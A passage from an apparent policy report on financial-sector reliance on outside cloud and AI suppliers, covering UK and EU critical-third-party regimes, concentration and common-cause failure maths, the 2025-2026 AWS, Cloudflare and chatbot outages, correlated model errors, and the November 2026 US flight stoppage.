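Parliament created the powers over suppliers in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect at the start of 2025, but they applied to nobody for 18 months, until the first suppliers were designated. In October 2025 a cloud outage hit many financial firms at once. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* treats the outage as part of the background to the designations. In a January 2026 report, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to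 AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in April (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Her objection was fair as far as the Bank's research was concerned, since it had already surveyed firms about AI three times. But the committee had the stronger case on the powers over suppliers, because the rules could not improve resilience while they applied to no company.

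The regime leaves out two things that matter for AI, specialist developers and the quality of a model's output. All four designated companies are cloud and technology groups, and none is a company that only makes models. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms.

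Suppose a bank uses a developer's model, hosted in one of the four clouds, to flag suspicious payments. If the data centre fails, the regulators can demand an explanation from the cloud company. But if the developer updates the model and it starts flagging twice as many honest customers, the cloud has not failed, so the regulators would have to deal with the bank, which may not know about the update.

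### The EU's register of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also lets regulators oversee suppliers directly. But it starts from a detailed list that every financial firm must keep.

The list is a *register of information* about the bank's contracts for information and communication technology. The bank uses standard templates to name each supplier, the service, the business function it supports and whether that function is critical or important. For services that support the critical functions, the bank also rates how hard the supplier would be to replace and names the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service. The register ranks each company in this chain, with the bank's direct supplier at rank one, a company that the supplier relies on at rank two, and so on.

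The registers become more useful when regulators put them together, which works in four steps.

1. Each bank sends its register to its national supervisor.
2. The national supervisors pass the registers on to three EU authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets.
3. The EU authorities match entries by the suppliers' official identification codes, so that a company counts as one supplier even if 500 banks have spelled its name in different ways. They can then see how many firms rely on it, how important those firms are, which functions are at stake and how easily the firms could replace it.
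4. They notify the suppliers that look critical, consider any objections and publish a list.

The EU's first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). It is broader than the UK's. According to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, it includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and those of Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, which sell financial data. It also includes the telecoms company Orange and the IT services firm Tata Consultancy Services.

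One of the three EU authorities takes the lead for each company on the list. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that withholds information faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service. Such an order would be hard to carry out for a cloud that hundreds of banks use, because the suspension could do as much damage as the risk it was meant to remove.

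| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers? | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | Three EU authorities together |
| Which suppliers so far? | Four cloud and technology companies | 19 companies, including data, telecoms and IT services firms |
| When did oversight of them start? | July 2026 | After the list of November 2025 |
| Are specialist AI developers included? | No | No, but officials expect it |

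The last row may change soon. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that DORA could eventually reach specialist AI companies, under the framework that already covers large cloud providers. Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, and Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) go slightly further, reporting that officials expect direct supervision. No authority has named a company or a date.

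The EU could add an AI developer to DORA's list of critical providers without a new law. DORA already treats a model that a bank uses over the internet under a continuing contract as a technology service, so a developer could qualify once the registers show that enough important firms rely on it for critical functions. But the registers may not show this. If a bank buys a developer's model through a cloud company's platform, its contract is with the cloud company, and the developer appears only as a subcontractor at rank two, if at all. Regulators who counted only direct contracts would overestimate banks' dependence on cloud companies and underestimate their dependence on developers.

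The UK is building something similar. *PS7/26* (2026), a March policy statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), requires banks, building societies, insurers and larger credit unions to submit a structured register of their *material* third-party arrangements. The PRA had proposed to define these as arrangements risky enough that the firm needs to check or govern them closely. Supervisors already expected banks to keep a register of outsourcing, but the new one also covers other important suppliers. Firms must also notify the PRA before they start or significantly change a material arrangement. The PRA plans to use the data to identify suppliers to recommend to the Treasury.

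### Measuring how much banks depend on a supplier

Registers help only if people know what to look for in them. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, set out indicators for monitoring finance's reliance on outside AI. The indicators cover criticality, concentration and substitutability.

*Criticality* depends on the work the AI supports. A week-long failure of a model that drafts internal emails would do little harm, but an hour-long failure of one that approves card payments would be serious. A rough measure of criticality is the share of high-materiality systems in the UK survey that come from outside providers.

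*Concentration* is the extent to which firms rely on the same few suppliers. The UK survey found that the three largest cloud and computing providers had 79% of reported relationships. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three providers had 73% for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data. These figures suggest that banks spread their business more widely among model developers than among cloud providers, which gives some support to the UK's decision to start with cloud providers.

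*Substitutability*, the ease of switching to another supplier, is the hardest of the three to measure. Each bank judges it when filling in DORA's templates, but a bank that has never tried to switch is guessing. A replacement model may take an afternoon to connect but months to test, because the bank has to learn where the new model makes mistakes. The best evidence would be a timed trial in which the bank runs the service on another supplier's model.

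All three properties matter together. Regulators could leave a supplier alone if every bank used it for something trivial, or for something that other suppliers could take over within hours.

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl index*. It takes each supplier's percentage share, squares it and adds up the squares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so large suppliers count for much more than small ones. The index is 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market and 100 when a hundred suppliers have 1% each. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. If the three largest cloud providers in the UK survey split their 79% evenly, they alone would add about 2,080 to the index, and any uneven split would add more. However,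 the 79% is a share of reported relationships, which may differ in size.

An invented example shows how the answer can depend on where regulators look. Six banks of equal size use AI to screen payments. Two buy it from vendor A, two from vendor B and two from vendor C. Each vendor has a third of the market, so the index is 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333. That is fairly concentrated, but if one vendor fails, the other four banks can still screen payments.

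The vendors also need somewhere to run their software. The table gives the index at the cloud layer for three arrangements.

| Who hosts the vendors | Cloud shares | Index for clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Each vendor uses a different cloud | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 3,333 |
| Two vendors share a cloud | 66.7%, 33.3% | 5,556 |
| All three vendors share a cloud | 100% | 10,000 |

In the last row, the six banks use three vendors that all run on the same cloud. When that cloud fails, all six banks stop screening payments at the same time. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together because they share a supplier, component, model or location.

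No bank could tell from its own outages whether the vendors share a cloud. If each cloud is down on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, and nothing else goes wrong, each bank loses its screening on one day in a hundred either way. With three separate clouds, all six banks lose it on the same day only once in a million days (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about once in 2,700 years. With one shared cloud, this happens about once every hundred days. The shared cloud is far more dangerous, but only somebody who looks at all six banks can see this.

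Bank 1's register lists one vendor and perhaps one cloud behind it, which looks ordinary. An authority that combines the direct contracts of all six banks finds three vendors and a concentration index of 3,333. It finds the shared cloud, and the index of 10,000, only if the combined entries also list subcontractors. A combined DORA register should reveal the cloud, because screening payments is very likely a critical function and the templates cover the subcontractors behind such functions. It might miss the cloud if the banks used the same vendors for something they had rated as unimportant. The UK's register would reveal it only to the extent that firms list companies beyond the one they signed with.

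Concentration can also occur at the model layer. If the three vendors used three different clouds but all built their products on one developer's model, the index would be 3,333 for both vendors and clouds, but 10,000 for models. A faulty update to the model could then disrupt all six banks even while every data centre ran normally. This is the best argument for bringing AI developers into DORA, and it doesn't depend on developers being larger or less reliable than cloud providers.

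A weakness of the index is that its value depends on what someone chooses to count. Suppose bank 1 holds half of all deposits and the other five hold 10% each. Weighted by deposits, vendor A's share is 60% and the others have 20% each, so the vendor index rises from 3,333 to 4,400 without any bank changing its supplier. The weighted version is probably more informative about financial stability, but a regulator concerned with how many towns lose their banking services might prefer to count banks.

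### What it costs to keep the records

Firms have mostly accepted the aim of the UK register but disputed its cost. The PRA received 35 responses to its proposals, 19 of which addressed its cost-benefit estimate. Several doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs. Some pointed out that they had spent far more on DORA than the PRA expected them to spend on its rules, and others thought that small firms would suffer most.

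The PRA stood by its method, which used past reporting costs and information from a random sample of firms, and noted that its critics had supplied no new figures. It also reduced the burden by merging three incident reports into one form that firms update, removing data fields, and letting firms submit information once for all the regulators. The comparison with DORA is the firms' best evidence, since it draws on money they have spent. But it isn't quite fair, because DORA also covers security testing, contracts and internal controls, while the PRA was estimating only the cost of reporting.

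Some of the savings came from exempting firms, so the reports are incomplete. Credit unions with less than £50 million in assets don't have to notify the PRA of their important suppliers, but they seem unlikely to endanger the financial system. The exemption for UK branches of foreign banks is more questionable, because many large banks operate in London this way. If several of them relied on one AI vendor, the reports would not show it.

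Firms also don't have to report near misses. A near miss can reveal a shared weakness just as well as an actual outage, and does much less harm, so the PRA has given up useful information to keep the number of reports down.

### Powers over companies based elsewhere

The designated suppliers make most of their important decisions outside the countries that oversee them. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about the EU's list for this reason. The list includes some EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg signs the contracts and can answer letters, but it may have no say over when engineers in Seattle change the software.

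DORA gives the EU authorities some power over suppliers from outside the EU. If they designate such a supplier as critical, it has to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months or banks must stop using it. The authorities can also inspect premises abroad, but only if the company consents and the other country's authorities don't object. The subsidiary requirement gives regulators a company to fine, but it does less to give them access to where the supplier makes its decisions.

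The UK asks less of these suppliers than the EU does. A&O Shearman notes that a critical third party must give the UK regulators a UK address for legal documents, and that the regulators dropped a proposal to require a law firm or similar UK body at that address. Of the four companies that the Treasury designated, only the Oracle one is a UK company. The regulators rely more on cooperation, and have signed a memorandum of understanding with the EU authorities on overseeing such suppliers. The memorandum doesn't give either side any authority in the United States, but it should help with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are on both the UK and EU lists and would otherwise receive two sets of questions about the same outage.

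In practice, regulators' leverage comes from the market. UK and EU banks are valuable customers, so a cloud company has good reason to keep them and their supervisors content. The threat to leave is weaker when a supplier is hard to replace, which gives regulators less leverage over those suppliers. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, argues that UK finance can be sovereign without owning its technology, as long as it has capability, control and choice. That is reasonable, but three companies account for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, so many firms may lack choice.

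### Who is responsible when a supplier fails

Direct oversight could also make banks careless. A risk manager who knows that three regulators are watching Microsoft may see little point in examining Microsoft again, and a board may take designation to mean that regulators have approved the company.

The FCA states that designation is not authorisation, and that the new regime adds to the existing outsourcing rules without replacing them. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for a failure. If a designated cloud service goes down, the PRA expects reports from both the cloud company and the affected banks, because each will know things that the other doesn't.

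This settles the legal question better than the practical one, because a bank can be fully responsible for a system it doesn't know in depth. Fewer than a quarter of respondents to the UK survey reported deep knowledge of outside AI. To meet its duty to plan for failure, a bank can practise working without the system, which doesn't require the supplier's help. But it has the same reason to skip this practice as the two rival firms had to drop their fallbacks.

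The regulators could also share more of what they learn with banks. The PRA says it will share anonymised findings about industry-wide trends from incident reports where appropriate. Bank 1 in the example would gain more from a specific warning that its vendor and its rivals' vendors all run on one cloud. Regulators have reasons to be careful with details of shared dependencies, which would help an attacker choose a target and might expose commercial secrets. They could still tell each bank about the shared dependencies behind its own services without naming the other banks, so that it could look for a fallback on a different cloud.

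## Failures that hit many AI users at once

An outage can expose a shared dependency that nobody had written down. Three large outages interrupted AI services between October 2025 and September 2026. Amazon and the internet company Cloudflare published detailed accounts of theirs, but the cause of the third is still partly unknown.

### The AWS failure of October 2025

The most popular Amazon Web Services (AWS) region, or group of data centres, is in Northern Virginia. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers using that region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book.

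1. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest list into use.
2. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor installed one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally installed its old list over the new one. Its check had been right at the time but was now out of date.
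4. The second Enactor then deleted old lists, including the one that was now in use. DynamoDB had no addresses left, and no Enactor could install another list, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

AWS runs several Enactors so that the work continues if one fails. This fault could happen only with at least two Enactors, because one had to overtake the other.

Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but almost 12 hours of the outage remained. While DynamoDB was down, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to restore contact with all of them at once and fell so far behind that its attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new virtual servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks classed working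 equipment as faulty and removed it. Engineers switched off these automatic removals at 9:36 am. AWS puts the end of the outage at 2:20 pm, about 14 and a half hours after the first fault, but it didn't finish restoring some customers' data-analysis systems until 4:05 am on 21 October.

The failure affected more than 75 AWS services, according to Converge Digest, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was also down for hours. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, so a firm with a model on one of them might not have noticed the failure until it needed another server.

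For almost three hours, AWS customers couldn't open or read support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account details sent it incorrect responses, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to respond incorrectly. Customers got a much better explanation afterwards, because AWS has committed to publishing a summary of every failure this broad and keeping it online for at least five years.

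### The Cloudflare failure of November 2025

Cloudflare handles traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. Part of its filter is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a list of traits to consider. A database query rebuilds this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network.

Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage on 18 November 2025 to a change that engineers made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, a query began to return duplicate entries for a list of traits used by the company's traffic software. The list normally held about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites began to see error pages at about 11:20.

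Engineers were updating the database gradually, so some runs of the query still produced a good list. The network recovered and failed repeatedly, which made the team suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down too, strengthening the suspicion. The team took more than two hours to identify the list as the cause. By 14:30 an older version of the list had restored most traffic, and everything was working by 17:06.

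ThousandEyes (2025), an internet monitoring service, detected within minutes that servers were returning errors but network connections were sound. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies affected. A business that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could therefore have lost both, even though neither company's models had failed.

Visitors could see from the error page that Cloudflare had a problem, but many of Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Cloudflare's own test for bots. Sites on an older version of the traffic software stayed up, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so those that blocked suspected bots turned real people away. To their owners, this would have looked like normal bot filtering.

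### Three chatbots on one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026. Outages are common at each, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Service | Length of outage | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 hours 50 minutes, from 13:26 UTC | An "infrastructure issue" |
| ChatGPT | 34 minutes, from 14:43 UTC, with more errors later | A routing error |
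| Grok | 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |

These times come from the companies' status records, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but didn't name them (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of SpaceX's computing customers. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus, SpaceX's computing complex in the Memphis area, and its sister site Colossus II, according to a SpaceX share-offering document quoted by Willison (2026).

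It is therefore plausible that Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. But no company has confirmed this, and Anthropic's statement didn't name an outside provider, as CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* pointed out. There is less reason to link ChatGPT's outage to the other two, because it started 77 minutes after Claude's and OpenAI gave a separate explanation for it.

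Coincidence is also more plausible than it sounds, because AI services fail often. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes a count of days on which user complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. Four AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. If the count treats each app separately, that is about one day in seven per app. Some of the increase may reflect growth in the number of users. Still, if each of three services had a bad day one day in ten, unrelated failures would hit all three on the same day about once in a thousand days, and within the same few hours less often.

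Users could find out what was broken much more easily than why. Anthropic reported that it had identified the cause after 15 minutes, and it listed the affected models after 24 minutes, but its updates that morning didn't describe the cause. Duke University's IT office passed on news of each service to its users and confirmed only at 18:33 UTC that OpenAI's services were back, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). The public record also contains at least one doubtful detail. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) includes Google's Gemini among the outages that companies had confirmed, but eWeek reported that Google had not confirmed a widespread outage at the time.

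### Losing a model to a decision

Customers can also lose access to a model that is working properly. On 1 July 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reported the return of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models. In TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, Ben Lipczynski of the software support company Origina links the interruption to export controls, the rules on what technology a company may supply abroad. He writes that a single outside decision took away a capability businesses relied on, "seemingly overnight". He gives no dates and doesn't measure the damage, so his account shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

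Anthropic restored Fable 5 with more safeguards. Requests that trigger its security controls now go to another Claude model, Opus 4.8. A bank's security team, which has good reasons to ask about attacks, might get some answers from a model it hadn't tested for that work. The fallback also depends on Anthropic. On 3 September, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had more errors than usual, and Opus 4.8 was one of the last two models to recover.

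Preparing for a decision that cuts off access to a model requires different measures from preparing for a technical fault. Running the same model in a second cloud can help during a fault, but not if an export rule bars the company from supplying the model. A second American supplier might face the same rule. A firm outside the United States could keep a backup supplier from another country, or an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own machines. The open-weight model would probably be less capable, but no supplier could switch it off remotely.

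Suppliers depend on other companies' decisions too. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their computing agreement with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or about two and a half to four months of payments under the agreement. If the move went badly, it would also affect Anthropic's customers, who have no part in the contract.

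### Why averages hide joint failures

In the invented example of six banks, a shared cloud made joint failures far more common. This effect grows with the number of firms. If ten firms each lose their AI service on 1% of days, the chance that all ten lose it on a given day is 10⁻²⁰ if their failures are independent, but 1% if one shared system causes every failure.

Whether their failures are independent or share a cause, the ten firms together can expect to lose 100 days of service over 1,000 days. Independent failures would be spread over about 96 separate days, nearly all of them with only one firm down, while a shared cause would take down all ten firms at once on ten days.

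Ten firms failing together do more than ten times the harm of one firm failing, because no rivals are left to serve their urgent customers. As an illustration, suppose that each firm has a 1% chance of failing on any given day and that harm equals the square of the number of firms that are down. The average daily harm is then 0.109 if the firms fail independently and 1 if they fail from a shared cause, about nine times as much. If harm were proportional to the number of firms down, the two averages would be equal.

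Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often use the *beta-factor model*, which they developed for the backup systems of nuclear plants. It divides a system's failures into those with their own causes and a share, β (beta), whose cause disables every system at once. If each of *n* systems fails with probability *q* on a given day, then

P(all fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

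The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs. The second is the chance that all *n* systems fail separately on the same day. With *q* at 1%, the average time between joint failures is as follows.

| β | Two systems | Three systems | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 days | 1 million days | 10²⁰ days |
| 1% | about 5,000 days | about 9,900 days | 10,000 days |
| 10% | about 925 days | about 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
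| 100% | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |

A wait of 10²⁰ days is about 20 million times the age of the universe, so getting such a number for real firms is a reason to doubt the assumption of independence. If even one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, ten systems fail together about every 27 years. Beyond the second or third system, how often they all fail together depends almost entirely on β, and adding more systems barely helps.

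The model is crude because its shared cause always disables everything. The AWS failure did not affect servers that were already running, and some Claude models recovered well before others. β is also hard to estimate. Suppose a firm records 20 outages at its main supplier, and its backup was also down during two of them. Its best estimate of β is about 10%, but with so few outages, the record is consistent with anything from about 1% to 32%.

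### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models can also fail together while every system is running, by giving the same wrong answer. This is harder to notice than an outage, because a firm that uses a second model to check the first gets a warning only when the two disagree.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice among three wrong options. On the second, which covered 349 models and where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

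Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. A firm that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks. Tempting wrong options attract people too, so a class of students would probably also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and be marked wrong. This could partly explain why the most accurate models seem to share the most errors.

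Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model chosen at random from the same set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so error may not explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom one model underrates is much less likely to get a second opinion than the number of firms suggests.

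Later tests found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, so a smaller panel of strong models might have done better. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would need some way to recognise the right answer when most models chose a different one.

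Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. They compared 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false one. For models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on false claims, that rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

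where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. When errors are rare, ρ has nearly the same effect as β does for outages.

In one set of tests that read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A firm choosing a model to check another should therefore consider accuracy before who made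 the model.

Adding more checkers also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much independent information as two.

They also offer a test that users can run without knowing the right answers. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The test misses cases where both models confidently choose the wrong side, so a clean result doesn't prove the models are right.

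### What a second supplier can do

A second supplier protects a firm much better against outages than against shared errors. A firm with one supplier that is down 1% of the time loses about 88 hours of service a year. If it can switch instantly to a second supplier with the same failure rate, and 10% of failures have a shared cause, the loss falls to about nine and a half hours. A third supplier would prevent only another 42 minutes of downtime a year, so most firms would do better to look for what the first two have in common.

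A firm that keeps a second AI supplier as a backup has to pay for another subscription, adapt its instructions and software to the second model, test that model, and repeat the tests whenever either supplier changes something. It may also have to give the second supplier access to confidential data. A firm that can't afford this for all its uses of AI could do it for the few where a day's interruption would be serious.

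After the October failure, AWS customers debated whether to run services in several regions or leave the public cloud altogether (InfoQ, 2025). AWS's own account partly supports using several regions. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though they fell out of date. But using several regions wouldn't have protected some users of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data. They couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made every region rely on a login system in Virginia.

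Drills don't easily reveal this kind of hidden layer. If a firm disconnects its main supplier as a test, the backup works because whatever the two suppliers share is still running. To find what they share, the firm would need to know which companies carry each supplier's traffic, host its models and handle its logins. EU regulators now ask for this kind of information in finance. Shared dependencies are harder to trace when suppliers spread their own risk. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others for computing. This protects Anthropic from losing all its computing at once, but makes it more likely that a customer's other supplier uses at least one of the same data centre companies.

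The fallback can also fail because too many firms choose it. Suppose two suppliers each have capacity for 100 units of work and normally do 80. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other faces 160 units and must turn away at least 60. Both would have to leave half their capacity idle to cover for each other fully, which is expensive when computing power is scarce. On 3 September, ChatGPT failed after Claude, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. The order of events would also fit customers switching from Claude to ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that extra demand contributed.

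Each firm may reasonably plan to use the same spare capacity, just as each of the two rivals planned to rely on the other's fallback. Suppliers could reserve capacity for hospitals and payment systems for a fee. Customers could check whether their contracts guarantee them capacity or only let them request it. For work that can't wait, staff who can still do it by hand remain the backup least likely to depend on the same cloud, model or queue as everyone else.

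## The US flight stoppage of November 2026

Air traffic controllers in the United States have backup lines for their radar and radio, but on Friday 13 November 2026 the main and backup lines became unreliable at the same time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, says in *Nationwide Ground Stop* that the trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. The trouble spread to 17 of the 22 "en route" centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and at about 3:54 pm the FAA halted departures across the country.

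More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Controllers never lost radar and radio completely, so they could still guide these aircraft down. The FAA exempted medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement. By 7:05 pm, 827 flights had diverted. Departures resumed at 8:15 pm, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). The stoppage was the third nationwide halt in 25 years and the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

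The stoppage disrupted more than 18,000 flights and affected 1.5 million passengers, with heavy delays and cancellations for three days, according to Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the halt did not directly cause all of them, as Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

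### Why people suspected AI

Three days earlier, the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to the airspace of all 22 centres. The $875 million system, from the startup Air Space Intelligence, combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will build up. Specialists at a single site near Washington study the predictions and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) also reports the FAA's results from a trial around Washington, where SMART helped to reroute 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes on each.

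On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the SMART software. They wrote that controllers and other safety staff had apparently had little or no input into its development and had received limited training. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that lawmakers also sought a pause in the Washington-area rollout.

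Within an hour of the halt, people on cable news and social media were blaming SMART. It was in its first week of national use, and America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a page that tracked the evidence as it came in, noted that timing was "the whole case for blaming it". Controllers could still work without SMART, but not without the telecoms network that had failed, which few passengers had previously had reason to think about.

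### The search for the cause

The FAA's first statement on Friday mentioned communication problems at several centres and promised updates. By 5:37 pm officials were blaming a temporary telecoms outage. The Department of Homeland Security saw no evidence of a link to SMART but had not ruled one out. Passengers could therefore learn roughly what kind of system had failed, but not why. That evening, sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026)). Also that evening, officials spoke of overloaded switches and routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network.

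On Saturday the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, pointed to L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network. L3Harris had been updating old technology at a remote site, Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. Duffy thought the cause was either a contractor's error or faulty equipment.

The FAA named two sites on Sunday, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris had been installing a new router at El Dorado to replace copper lines with fibre, and had finished similar work at Amarillo about three weeks earlier. The FAA reported a surge of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The network stabilised once L3Harris had isolated both sites. As a precaution, the FAA disabled one function on about 60 similar routers, though Duffy put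 the number at 69 (both figures from Ryan, 2026, *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*). Airlines now knew that engineers had contained the fault, but nobody could yet tell them what it was.

The next day the Arkansas router was in an L3Harris laboratory in Florida, according to Fanelli (2026), in *FAA*. Later that week Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem. The router's maker replied that the device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

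On 30 November, after the busy Thanksgiving travel period, L3Harris said it had found an incompatibility between two types of router, which the switch from copper to fibre had made worse. The next day the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a more detailed account. Technicians had first tried to install the El Dorado device on 21 October and failed. They returned on 13 November and again had trouble, because of a flaw in the fibre line, but this time a technician "ultimately forced it through". Bedford said this set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with signals (Associated Press, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026).

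The failed attempt in October was a warning. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, so its technicians may have thought the trouble at El Dorado was a minor local problem.

### How messages flood a network

About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds is 200 to 250 a second. Modern network equipment can handle that easily, but older equipment has much less capacity. Many telephone-type circuits carry 64 kilobits (8,000 bytes) a second, so 250 messages a second of only 32 bytes each would fill one. Radar data and controllers' voices would then have to compete with useless messages for capacity.

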